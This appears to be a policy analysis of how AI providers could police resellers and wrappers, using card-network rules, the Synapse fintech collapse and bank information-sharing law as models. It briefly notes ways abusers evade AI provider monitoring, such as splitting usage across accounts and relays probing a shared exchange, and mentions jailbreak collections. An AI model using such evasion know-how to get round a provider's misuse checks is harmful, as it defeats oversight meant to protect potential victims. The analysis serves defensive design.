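Mastercard's threshold is now $10 million. It had earlier risen from $100,000 to $1 million, according to the trade magazine Digital Transactions. Mastercard also exempts low-risk sellers such as schools, hospitals and utilities. It waives the requirement for other large sellers if the acquirer and facilitator meet several conditions. For instance, the acquirer must have read-only access to the facilitator's systems and review at least 5% of its newly signed sub-merchants every month.

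### What the network can see

Each payment message must carry one code for the facilitator and another for the sub-merchant. If the codes are missing, the acquirer must send Mastercard a quarterly report on every sub-merchant, with its name, location, line of business, sales and chargebacks. The facilitator must also keep each sub-merchant's address and website, and Mastercard can ask for them.

Mastercard can see that 40 chargebacks all came from one seller, even when a payment facilitator has thousands of sellers. OpenAI's safety identifiers could similarly let it tell a wrapper's users apart, but OpenAI only recommends that wrappers use them.

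### Counting fraud and disputes

Each month, Visa calculates a ratio for payments made without the physical card, which are mostly online. It adds the number of payments reported as fraud to the number of disputes and divides the total by the number of settled payments. One stolen-card purchase can count twice, once as a fraud report and once as a dispute.

Visa (2025) gives the thresholds below for the United States, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region. The merchant threshold was 2.2% until April 2026.

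| Who | Ratio | Minimum fraud reports and disputes in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Acquirer, "Above Standard" | 0.5% | 1,500 |
| Acquirer, "Excessive" | 0.7% | 1,500 |
| Merchant, "Excessive" | 1.5% | 1,500 |

If an acquirer settles 1,000,000 online payments in a month and receives 4,400 fraud reports and disputes, its ratio is 0.44%, which is below the threshold. Suppose one of its facilitators then signs up a website that sells 10,000 concert tickets it doesn't have, and 2,000 buyers dispute the charge. The acquirer now has 6,400 reports and disputes from 1,010,000 payments. This raises its ratio to 0.63%, which is over the threshold, although the website accounts for only about 1% of the payments.

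The payment company Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* lists a fee of $4 per report or dispute at this level. Visa doesn't charge an acquirer the first time it crosses a threshold in a 12-month period, so the acquirer would owe $25,600 only if it had already crossed one in the past 12 months.

If the acquirer were ten times as large, with the same starting ratio, the ticket seller would raise the acquirer's ratio only to 0.46%. The merchant threshold would still apply, because the seller's own ratio is 20% and its 2,000 disputes exceed the minimum of 1,500. The fee would be $8 per dispute, or $16,000. But a fraudster could stay below that minimum by splitting the sales between two websites, with 1,000 disputes each.

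Disputes also arrive late, because someone who buys a concert ticket may not complain until the night of the concert. Mastercard has tried to speed up the response. Since July 2026, it has required acquirers and facilitators to investigate possible scams within 72 hours, according to Corepay's *Mastercard’s New Scam Merchant Rules in 2026*.

After complaints from payment companies and merchants, Visa changed which disputes count in its formula, raised the thresholds to match and cut the fees. An AI provider would probably also need several attempts to get its formula right, and would have much less data to start from.

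### The termination list

A seller that loses its account with one acquirer could apply to another. To prevent this, Mastercard runs a shared list called MATCH (Member Alert to Control High-Risk Merchants). Acquirers add sellers they have dropped for serious reasons and must check the list before they sign a new seller.

Each entry has a code for the reason the seller was listed. According to PayCompass, a payments company, the reasons include illegal transactions, excessive chargebacks and identity theft. Mastercard automatically deletes entries after five years. Until then, a listed seller will have great difficulty getting another account.

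Getting off the list early is very hard. The Green Sheet, a trade magazine, describes only two usual grounds for removal. A seller listed for poor data security can fix the problem, and any seller can show that the acquirer listed it by mistake. There is no general exception for a seller that has replaced a dishonest manager and repaid every customer.

The appeal process is also weak. Normally, the acquirer that listed a seller is the one that asks Mastercard to remove the entry, so the seller has to persuade the same bank that dropped it. Designerly's *How to Get off the MATCH List (And Avoid Being Blacklisted Again)* explains that a seller can apply to Mastercard directly if the acquirer won't help, but its example is a data-security problem, which an approved examiner can certify as fixed. A seller accused of fraud can't get an equivalent certificate.

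The test for excessive chargebacks used to be unclear, and acquirers interpreted it inconsistently. The Green Sheet reported that Mastercard has settled on a rate above 1.5% and at least $5,000 in chargebacks. This threshold is clearer but can still be harsh on a small business. A furniture maker with 300 sales and five chargebacks of $1,040 each would meet both conditions.

The magazine told acquirers to expect more challenges from sellers whose figures don't support their listing. A seller that sues instead would probably have a better claim against the acquirer that reported it than against Mastercard. A sub-merchant has no contract with Mastercard and has agreed that Mastercard can cut it off for any reason.

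### Card rules for AI resellers

Anthropic could take the network's place in a similar system, with AWS as the acquirer, an aggregator as the facilitator and the aggregator's business customers as the sub-merchants. Each contract would have to give Anthropic the right to enforce its usage policy against the next firm down. Black Forest Labs' terms on Microsoft's Foundry already do this in part.

Registration would be the easiest rule to copy. Anthropic would at least know who was reselling Claude, and a public register would help customers tell an authorized reseller from a relay. Anthropic could also bar registered resellers from supplying its most capable models to other resellers. That would make users easier to trace but exclude honest distributors, such as those that sell the coding assistant.

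A usage threshold would be less reliable for AI than a sales threshold is for cards. Anthropic could require a direct agreement with any company that spends more than $1 million a year on Claude through an aggregator. This might catch a developer using millions of answers to train its own model, but it would miss the malware author with 210 requests, who spends almost nothing. Large users could also divide their spending among several accounts. A better rule would combine spending with the model's capabilities and the user's line of work, much as Mastercard requires registration for casinos of any size. Anthropic should also let the aggregator keep the customer, as Visa does for facilitators, or the aggregator will have a reason to hide its largest accounts.

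Financial penalties work only if the firm can pay them. An acquirer has capital and a bank supervisor, while a small AI reseller may have neither. Anthropic could require a deposit from resellers and return it after a year without serious problems.

A shared termination list would keep a reseller from moving to OpenAI the day after Anthropic banned it. But it would be more dangerous than MATCH in one respect, because AI providers sell their own applications and might list a reseller that competes with them. The list would need published reasons, evidence for each entry and notice to the reseller. Someone other than the provider that made the entry should hear appeals, and a reseller that fixed its controls should be able to get off the list in less than five years. Whether competitors may lawfully share such a list is a separate question.

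### Misuse without a complaint

Visa can calculate its ratio because cardholders read their statements and want their money back. Most victims of AI misuse can't connect the harm to a particular request, and some misuse, such as writing malware that hasn't been released, has no victim yet to complain.

Visa detects one kind of abuse without relying on complaints. In an enumeration attack, criminals test huge numbers of possible card details to find those that work. Visa's software identifies these attempts, and a merchant crosses the threshold when they number at least 300,000 in a month and make up at least 20% of its authorization requests. An AI provider could likewise count how many of each reseller's requests its filters flag.

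This works for enumeration because the attacks are so large, but serious AI misuse may be a tiny share of a reseller's traffic. In the earlier example, 60 of a chat front end's 10.5 million requests were pieces of a malware project. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000 would produce about 10,500 false alarms. The rate would then mostly measure the filter's mistakes, and a reseller that served security researchers would look worse than one that served criminals who disguised their requests well. The provider also can't calculate this rate itself when a cloud platform keeps the prompts.

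It would be fairer to penalize a reseller only for cases a human reviewer has confirmed, and to use the raw rate of flags to decide which resellers to look at first. Cases the reseller finds and reports itself shouldn't count against it, because otherwise it would be better off not looking for abuse. Visa similarly excludes disputes that a merchant resolves early.

Anthropic could also measure a reseller's controls, rather than its users' behavior, by regularly repeating the trial sign-ups and test prompts from its initial review. If the reseller accepted 30 of 100 defective sign-ups and missed 60 of 100 test prompts, its failure rates would be 30% and 60%. These rates wouldn't measure how much misuse had occurred, but they wouldn't depend on victims coming forward, and the reseller couldn't improve them by hiding incidents. Anthropic could give the reseller a deadline to lower them.

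## What happened when banks left customer checks to fintech partners?

In the United States, some banks let technology companies find customers, check their identities and keep the records of how much money each customer had. One of those companies, Synapse, went bankrupt in 2024, and its partner banks struggled to work out how much they owed each customer. Regulators have also ordered banks with such partnerships to fix their customer checks.

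### One savings account, three companies

Suppose a nurse opens a savings account through a phone app and deposits $1,000. The company behind the app is a fintech, or financial technology company. It has no banking license, so it needs a licensed bank, called a sponsor bank, to hold the money. A middleware company connects the two by passing on instructions and keeping records. The industry calls this banking-as-a-service.

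The nurse's money may go into a pooled account, which holds many people's money. The bank sees one large balance, and the middleware company's ledger shows that $1,000 of it belongs to her.

The *Joint Statement on Banks’ Arrangements with Third Parties*, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued in July 2024, describes how much work a bank may hand to a fintech or middleware company. That company may verify who customers are, check them against sanctions lists, monitor their transactions, report suspicious ones, keep the main ledger and handle complaints. This is outsourcing rather than formal reliance, and the bank is still responsible for any failure to follow the law.

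Banks agree to this because the apps bring them deposits and revenue, often from far outside their own area. The agencies warned that a company that profits from growth may neglect the checks, and that a bank relying on the company's deposits may be reluctant to drop it.

### How Synapse kept the records

Synapse began operating in 2014 and opened accounts for about 100 fintech companies at four banks: American Bank, AMG National Trust, Evolve Bank & Trust and Lineage Bank. Jelena McWilliams, the trustee who took charge of the bankrupt company, has given the fullest account of its records. She previously led the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits and supervises many banks.

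As McWilliams explained in *Amended Chapter 11 Trustee's Initial Status Report* (2024), Synapse often used different banks for different parts of one app's business. The nurse's $1,000 might go to one bank, while a $400 withdrawal came from another. The first bank would then hold $400 too much and the second $400 too little until they settled, and they would need the ledger to find the mismatch.

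In 2020 or later, Synapse began moving customers to a program run by its subsidiary, Synapse Brokerage. Over several months, the subsidiary transferred about $650 million from Evolve to AMG and other banks, and some of that money then moved again. Synapse and its subsidiary shared employees and a single ledger database.

Signs of trouble appeared before the bankruptcy. In 2023, Synapse's audit committee hired the investigations firm Kroll to audit and reconcile the ledgers. Lineage says it discovered that fall that Synapse had put about $60 million of customers' money into a reserve account meant to secure Synapse's own obligations to the bank. Lineage moved the money to a pooled account for the customers and ended its contract with Synapse in March 2024.

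### Locked out

Synapse filed for bankruptcy on April 22, 2024, and asked the court to approve a sale of all its assets for $9.7 million. The buyer withdrew in May because a settlement between Synapse and Evolve fell through. On May 13, Evolve told the court that it had lost access to Synapse's computer systems and had to freeze customers' accounts. Synapse ran out of money and dismissed its remaining employees on May 24, the day McWilliams became trustee.

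About 85,000 customers of one app, Yotta, reported that they couldn't get into their accounts, according to Banking Dive. McWilliams told federal regulators that many people could no longer pay for food and other basic expenses, PYMNTS reported in *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report*. Deposit insurance didn't help them because it covers the failure of a bank, not of a company between the bank and its customers.

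The records still existed, but Evolve found the ledger difficult to interpret without help from people who knew the system, and those people had just lost their jobs. McWilliams had no money to rehire them or to pay forensic accountants. She instead asked the banks to compare their records with one another and sent their questions to Synapse's former chief executive.

The ledger data was also at risk because it was held by outside technology companies that Synapse could no longer pay. In June, the database company MongoDB gave notice that it would end its service within two weeks over unpaid bills, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee Fights to Retain Crucial Data*.

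On June 6, the four banks held about $180 million. The ledgers showed that customers were owed about $265 million, so $85 million appeared to be missing. McWilliams later put the shortfall at $65 million to $96 million. Nobody had fully reconciled the ledgers, so some of the gap may be due to bad bookkeeping rather than lost money.

### What customers got back

McWilliams (2025), in *Chapter 11 Trustee’s Fifteenth Status Report*, listed what each bank had reported paying by February 2025.

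| Bank | Pooled or other customer money held | Paid to customers |
|---|---|---|
| AMG | $110.3 million | $110.0 million |
| Lineage | $62.1 million | $59.1 million |
| Evolve | $46.9 million in pooled accounts | Total not disclosed |
| American Bank | About $42,000 | Nothing |

Evolve reported that it had made first payments to everyone it owed money from the pooled accounts, according to its own reconciliation. It had also paid $9.6 million from another type of account.

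By then the banks had paid out most of the $219 million they froze in May 2024. Most customers may still not have recovered everything, because the banks had held less than the ledgers recorded. McWilliams found that the shortfall affected only some of the banks and seemed to predate the bankruptcy. A customer's recovery could therefore depend on which bank Synapse had put the money in, and the customer had probably not chosen that bank.

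McWilliams never established where the missing money went. She offered Synapse's data to federal and state regulators and to private parties, but none would take it because preserving it was too expensive and complicated. She then asked the court to dismiss the case or convert it to a liquidation, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*. In her motion, quoted in *Synapse Financial Trustee Seeks to End Chapter 11 Case*, she complained that some partner institutions had refused to provide their reconciliation data voluntarily.

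### The orders against Evolve, Blue Ridge and Lineage

Synapse's collapse was mainly a failure to keep track of money. The orders against sponsor banks say more about customer checks.

Examiners had found problems at Evolve before Synapse failed. The Federal Reserve's *Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent*, which it issued with Arkansas's bank regulator in June 2024, refers to an August 2023 examination that found weaknesses in how Evolve managed the risks of its fintech business. By January 2024, examiners had also found a violation of the anti-money-laundering program rules and weaknesses in sanctions compliance. Evolve agreed to:

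- define which ledger duties belonged to the bank and which to its fintech partners, including during a serious disruption;
- rate the risk of each partner, product and customer;
- hire outside reviewers for its anti-money-laundering program and its monitoring software;
- repair inadequate files on existing fintech customers, according to a timetable.

The order also required Evolve to get its supervisors' written approval before taking on new fintech partners, according to PYMNTS's *Evolve Was Served a Cease-and-Desist Order*. It didn't require Evolve to drop its existing partners.

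In August 2022, Blue Ridge Bank in Virginia signed an agreement with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC replaced the agreement in January 2024 with a stricter order, which appears in Blue Ridge Bankshares' *Current Report* (2024). The OCC found "systemic internal controls breakdowns", weak independent testing, too few compliance staff and a failure to correct problems the OCC had reported earlier. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings.

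Under the order, Blue Ridge needed the OCC's written non-objection before it signed a new fintech partner or offered a new product through an existing one. It could keep adding users through existing partners, but it had to send the OCC evidence that it was controlling the money-laundering risks of each partner and "subpartner". It also had to do an expanded review of its monitoring for suspicious activity, including high-risk customers who came through partners, and plan how to end partnerships quickly.

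The OCC also required Blue Ridge to keep capital equal to at least 10% of its assets by one standard measure. Capital absorbs losses before depositors do. The bank needs another $10 million of capital for every $100 million its assets grow, which makes deposits from a popular app more expensive to accept.

The OCC lifted the order in November 2025, according to CeFPro Connect's *Blue Ridge exits money laundering order as OCC lifts restrictions* (2025). The bank's chief executive told Banking Dive that it had hired a completely new risk management team.

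Lineage's order came later, and PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026) reported the settlement at the end of July 2026. By mid-September, the bank had renamed itself Harpeth Bank & Trust and was turning to community banking, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Rebrands as Harpeth in Community Banking Pivot* (2026).

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Banking Agencies Address Banking Arrangements with Third Parties*, noted an increase in enforcement actions before the banking agencies' July 2024 statement. The increase alone doesn't show that sponsor banks broke the rules more often than other banks, because examiners may have inspected them more closely.

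### The guidance, and its likely replacement

In June 2023, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC replaced their separate guidance on outside companies with joint guidance, according to *Banking regulators issue joint guidance on third-party risk management* (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). The new guidance covers every stage of a bank's relationship with another company, from choosing the company to ending the contract.

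The July 2024 statement was more specific about arrangements like Synapse's, though it added no new requirements. The agencies warned that a bank without sufficient access to the ledger may not be able to tell what it owes, which can delay customers' access to their money. They also warned about spreading tasks among several companies, some of which may have no contract with the bank. They suggested that a bank's contracts provide for moving accounts and data elsewhere if a partner fails.

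Two months later, the FDIC proposed a binding rule on record-keeping for pooled accounts. According to Orrick's *FDIC issues NPRM requiring banks to provide accurate record-keeping*, the FDIC's chairman wanted banks to know who actually owned the deposits, so they could pay those people even if the intermediary failed.

By 2026, the agencies were moving toward lighter supervision. In June, they reissued 15 guidance documents, including one on customer identification, to remove references to "reputation risk", according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators reissue 15 guidance documents removing ‘reputation risk’* (2026). In September, they and the regulator of credit unions proposed a replacement for the 2023 guidance. The table is based on the comparison in Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

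| | June 2023 guidance | September 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Closest oversight | Companies that support a bank's "critical activities" | Companies whose failure could cause a significant legal violation or financial harm |
| List of outside companies | The bank should list all of them | The bank may leave out many low-risk ones |
| New companies | May carry more risk | The bank may accept a short history or limited information if other factors compensate |
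| Role of examiners | No special deference to the bank | Consider the bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk |
| Responsibility for regulated activities | The bank | The bank |

Neither text is binding. The agencies have extended the comment deadline to December 16, 2026, and won't rescind the old guidance until the new version is final, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The July 2024 statement refers banks to the 2023 guidance, so the agencies would presumably need to revise or withdraw the statement as well.

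### Did supervisors overreact?

Critics argue that supervision of these partnerships has become a paperwork exercise that hurts small banks and new companies. A young fintech can't show ten years of audited results, however good its controls are. A small bank may not have enough staff to review every supplier at length, and it may have few other ways to attract deposits from outside its town.

The agencies now accept part of this criticism. They acknowledge that banks read the 2023 guidance as discouraging partnerships with newer companies, and they call the guidance "overly detailed". In May 2026, four trade groups for banks and fintech companies proposed reforms in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026). The groups' members would benefit from lighter rules, but the agencies' admission makes the complaint harder to dismiss.

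There is also evidence that some fintech companies lost their bank because of supervision. By November 2023, Blue Ridge had begun dropping dozens of partners, according to American Banker's *Blue Ridge Bank has been hit with its second regulatory action*. Some of those partners may have had good controls and lost their accounts because the bank lacked them.

The criticism is less persuasive for the orders themselves. The OCC gave Blue Ridge more than a year to correct known problems before it issued the stricter order. At Evolve, supervisors seem, if anything, to have acted slowly. Ten months passed between the August 2023 examination and the order, and Synapse's customers lost access to their money during that time. An earlier order might not have protected them, since Synapse's troubles involved several banks, but it could have made Evolve settle who was responsible for the ledger.

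The proposed guidance could also be too flexible. A bank might reasonably accept a fintech with a short history if the company has strong finances and experienced managers. But neither would help a bank that can't get the ledger when the company fails, so the agencies should make access to customer records an exception to the flexible approach.

The FDIC is in early talks with bank trade groups about a body that would certify technology companies after a voluntary review (Lucy, 2026, *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks*). This could reduce paperwork without dropping the checks, because fifty small banks could use one good review instead of each doing a hurried one. They would still need to check the terms of their own contracts, including what happens to the records if the company closes.

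### Records an AI provider can reach

Suppose the company that sells the coding assistant built on Claude sends Anthropic a separate code for each of its 40,000 users and promises to identify any of them on request. Three days after the company goes bankrupt, Anthropic finds that one user has been writing malware and asks for the name, but the staff have left and the database host is about to delete the company's account for nonpayment. Anthropic can block the code, but it can't tell investigators who the user was.

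A promise to hand over records is weak protection by itself. Evolve had to ask a court to restore its access to Synapse's system, and even the people with access needed help understanding the data.

Anthropic could require a high-risk reseller to give an independent custodian an up-to-date copy of the table that links codes to users. The custodian would release a single user's details in a serious abuse case, and would keep the table for a fixed period if the reseller closed. Anthropic wouldn't hold the names, which should ease concerns about privacy and competition. Every few months, Anthropic should test the arrangement by asking the custodian to trace a few codes from its own test accounts.

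This would be easier than preserving a bank ledger. A bank must know every customer's balance to the cent, while an AI provider needs to identify only the few users it investigates. But the table would be another target for hackers, so it wouldn't be worth keeping for a low-risk product such as the program that summarizes leases.

### When each firm thinks another is checking

After Synapse failed, several of its banks said the customers were somebody else's. Evolve argued that the people with money in the brokerage program were Synapse Brokerage's customers and that it had only processed their payments. Lineage claimed it had never made agreements with end users, and AMG had no official relationship with them either. By then the banks had an obvious reason to distance themselves, and they were arguing about money, not identity checks. Still, their statements show how an intermediary can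 leave every bank with a plausible reason to think the customer belongs to another firm.

The same could easily happen with AI. Suppose a wrapper buys access to Claude through an aggregator. The wrapper assumes Anthropic's filters will catch dangerous users, so it asks only for an email address. The aggregator assumes the wrapper knows its own users, and Anthropic assumes the aggregator has vetted the wrapper. Each assumption is reasonable, but nobody has checked who the users are.

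Separate contracts between each pair of firms may not solve this, because each contract can leave the job to the firm that hasn't signed it. All three firms should sign one short schedule that names a single firm for each task: verifying users, watching for abuse, keeping logs, answering questions and suspending accounts. The schedule should also state what evidence that firm must be able to produce. Spot checks can show Anthropic when a firm thinks another one handles its task, so that the gap can be found before an abusive user finds it.

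## Can firms lawfully warn each other about abusive customers?

US banks can warn each other about customers they suspect of money laundering, and a federal law protects them from liability if they follow its conditions. AI companies have begun to share information about attacks on their models, but they have no comparable protection. Like the card networks' termination list, such warnings could stop a banned customer from moving to a competitor.

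### Section 314(b)

Suppose six strangers each send $900 to a student's account, and within an hour the student forwards the money to a company's account at a second bank. The student's bank suspects that fraudsters are using the student to move stolen money, but it can't see where the company sends the money next, and the second bank can't see the six strangers. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets the two banks share what they know.

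*Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the conditions. Only firms that must run an anti-money-laundering program, such as banks, casinos and money transmitters, can take part. Each firm must file a notice with FinCEN and renew it every year. Before sharing anything, the student's bank must take reasonable steps to verify that the second bank has also filed a notice, usually by checking FinCEN's list.

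The second bank must keep the information secure and confidential. It may use the information only to identify or report money laundering or terrorist activity, to decide whether to keep an account or carry out a transaction, or to comply with anti-money-laundering rules.

If the banks meet these conditions, the statute protects both from claims by the student or the company, under federal law, state law or a contract, for sharing the information or for not telling them about it. But it does not protect everything a bank does afterwards. If the second bank closes the company's account because of a mistaken warning, the rule gives the company no way to see the warning or correct it.

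Sharing is voluntary, so the second bank may decline to answer. If it learns something that makes it suspicious, its ordinary duty to file a suspicious activity report applies. These reports are secret, so the student's bank can describe the six transfers but can't share its report or reveal that one exists, unless the two banks are filing a joint report.

### What banks may tell each other

FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020) set a fairly low threshold for sharing information. A bank needed a reasonable basis to believe that the information related to possible money laundering or terrorism, but it didn't have to reach a firm conclusion or identify criminal proceeds. It could share names, video footage and internet addresses, and could warn others about attempted transactions. A company that wasn't a financial institution could run an information-sharing association if all its members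 were financial institutions.

FinCEN replaced this fact sheet on June 12, 2026. The U.S. Treasury said the new version clearly covers suspected fraud, with examples such as several accounts that use similar identifying details. According to *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026), a client note from the law firm McDermott, banks may share information while the activity is still going on. They may also share it with a bank that has no known connection to the suspect, so a bank that has just turned a suspect away can warn others the suspect might try next.

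The protection for fraud warnings is less certain than the fact sheet suggests. Daniel Stipano, a former official at the national bank regulator, said in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that the statute covers money laundering and terrorism, not fraud itself. No court has tested the safe harbor, and a later administration could rewrite the guidance. Banks want Congress to put the protection for fraud warnings into law.

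### How much banks use it

The table combines figures from FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024), *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) and *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FinCEN rounded some of the figures down.

| Fiscal year | Registered firms | Firms citing 314(b) in a suspicious activity report | Reports citing it | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,790 | 1,300 | 26,400 | 0.6% |
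| 2024 | 6,100 | 1,693 | 48,223 | 1.0% |
| 2025 | 7,200 | 1,690 | 65,480 | 1.4% |

Use of 314(b) is growing quickly from a low base. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reports citing it rose by about a third while the number of firms citing it hardly changed, so the growth came from more reports per firm. Fewer than a quarter of registered firms cited it in 2025. According to Wipfli's *Data shows that your FinCEN filing is paying off*, the consultancy often finds in its audits that a client has registered but never sent or received a request.

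These figures miss some sharing. FinCEN encourages banks to mention 314(b) in their reports but doesn't require it, and a bank that learns something reassuring may file no report. The figures also don't show how many criminals banks caught because of a warning, or how many innocent customers lost an account.

### Singapore and the EU

Two newer systems give the customer more protection. Singapore's financial regulator launched COSMIC, a central platform for sharing customer information, with six large banks in April 2024. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation provides for information-sharing partnerships from July 2027.

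| | US, section 314(b) | Singapore, COSMIC | EU partnerships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reasonable basis for suspicion | Enough listed warning signs, with a higher threshold for volunteering information than for asking a question | A customer who presents a higher risk, or about whom a firm needs more information to judge the risk |
| Content | Almost any relevant information | Information about misuse of companies, trade finance and the financing of weapons proliferation | Identity, transactions, risk factors and suspicions |
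| Safeguards | Registration, limited uses and confidentiality | The bank must make its own assessment and let the customer explain before it ends the relationship | Supervisors check the arrangements first, and a firm must assess the information itself before acting on it |

COSMIC's most useful idea for AI is its rising threshold. A bank needs only modest grounds for concern to ask another bank about a customer, but it needs stronger grounds to put the customer on the shared watchlist, where a mistake has greater consequences.

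### What AI companies share

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Its six members in May 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, the member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. By February 2026, the companies had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards (the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*). "Threats" can include information about potential attackers, so the agreement may allow a warning about a particular customer. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident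 Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, and deciding whether to accept or keep a customer isn't one of them. The closest are profiling attackers and improving systems that detect misuse. Section 314(b), by contrast, expressly lets a bank use a warning to decide whether to open or keep an account.

Cooperation against distillation seems to go further. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and it isn't public whether the companies exchange account details or only descriptions of the attacks.

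On April 23, 2026, the White House promised in a memo to promote wider information sharing by US developers and to help them detect distillation attacks, according to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* added that the government would share intelligence with the companies. However, a memo can't protect companies from lawsuits over the information they share.

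The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible for such attacks and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A government list would work more like section 311 than section 314(b), because companies would receive an official finding instead of each other's suspicions.

The Forum warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to reporting duties. Banks' experience gives some reason to doubt this, because they are using section 314(b) more even though a warning under it can lead to a compulsory report. But banks already had a duty to report suspicious activity, so sharing added less to their burden than it might for an AI company.

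### Are clouds and resellers included?

Three Forum members belong to companies with large cloud businesses, but the Forum describes its members as organizations at the frontier of AI development. Google's member is Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, not Google Cloud. A warning that Anthropic sends to Amazon therefore may not reach the staff who investigate abuse on Bedrock. The Forum plans to include other frontier AI companies and explore sharing with governments, but its brief doesn't mention resellers.

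This is a serious gap. Suppose Anthropic confirms that one user of the chat front end with 50,000 users is writing malware. Anthropic knows that user only by an identifier code, which OpenAI or another wrapper couldn't use to identify the person. Only the front end can give a useful warning about the person, and it belongs to no exchange.

### Antitrust, privacy and contracts

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to refuse the same customers, they could face a claim that they had organized a boycott. They could also be tempted to discuss prices or release plans through a channel meant for security.

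Sharing facts is safer, provided each company decides for itself what to do. In 1925, the US Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information about contractors who were using certain contracts to cheat them. That precedent fits stolen cards and fraudulent accounts well, but it fits malware authors less well because their victims are someone other than the AI company.

Uncertainty may still discourage companies. The US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them, which the free-market think tank CEI criticized. The agencies have since asked for comments on new guidelines. Lawfare argued that perceived risk alone can deter cautious companies. But Evan Miller of the law firm V&E believes there is more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Companies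 can already ask the Justice Department for its view of a planned collaboration, which ProMarket recommends as a guard against a cartel.

The most heated part of the debate is about a broad exemption that AI companies have sought so that they can slow development together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A warning about a stolen card doesn't limit competition in the same way, and companies would have a better chance of winning support for such warnings if they kept the two proposals separate.

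Privacy law may be the larger obstacle for warnings about individuals. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis to share personal data. One such basis is a legitimate interest, which can include preventing fraud, but the company must weigh that interest against the person's rights, including access and correction. US law limits when some communications services can disclose what customers write, but is more lenient about other account records. How far those limits apply to AI chat services is unsettled, so firms sharing warnings would do better to leave out customers' prompts where possible.

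A provider that has promised in a contract to keep a business customer's data confidential also needs an exception for abuse warnings. A wrapper needs a similar clause in its terms with its users.

### What a safe harbor would add

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. ArcaMax reported that political objections had held up the law's long-term renewal. The law would probably cover a warning about an internet address used to spread malware, but not one about a user who asks a model how to make a biological weapon.

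Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill in July 2026 to fill part of this gap. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) describes an "affirmative defense" for AI developers that collaborate in good faith and exclusively to address a covered security risk. If sued, a company would typically have to raise this defense and prove that it met the conditions.

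A related House proposal, the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was worded more strongly. Under it, such sharing would not violate antitrust law, and the exemption would apply to "non-Federal entities", a phrase broad enough to include cloud providers and resellers. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether coordinated safety measures needed an exemption.

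The Senate bill's stated purpose is limited to antitrust. A customer could still sue over privacy or a broken promise of confidentiality, while section 314(b) protects banks from both kinds of claim. A fuller safe harbor would give companies the same protection in exchange for registration, limits on how they use shared information, and a duty to correct mistakes. The law would also need to set minimum controls for any reseller that wanted to join, in place of the anti-money-laundering program that banks are assumed to have under section 314(b).

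### A design for an AI exchange

Signals that identify a person need different thresholds from those that don't. The periods in the table are starting points that members could revise with experience.

| Signal | Threshold for sharing | Keep for | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack pattern, such as the wording of a jailbreak | One credible observation, with personal details removed | One year, then review | A researcher's test looks like an attack |
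| Account identifier, such as a code made from an email address or company number | A human reviewer confirms serious abuse | One year | An abuser used somebody else's identity |
| Payment fingerprint, a code that stands for one card | Confirmed abuse on two accounts that used the card | One year | The cardholder is a victim of theft |
| Internet address | Confirmed abuse and another matching signal | 30 days | Thousands of students share the address |

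An independent operator should run the exchange, as FinCEN allows for banks. It could use a secret key to turn email addresses into codes, so that an outsider with a list of addresses couldn't reproduce the codes. A member would submit a customer's details and learn only whether they matched an entry. The operator should also limit the number of queries and investigate unusual ones. Otherwise a relay could register as a small reseller and use the exchange to find out which of its accounts had been exposed.

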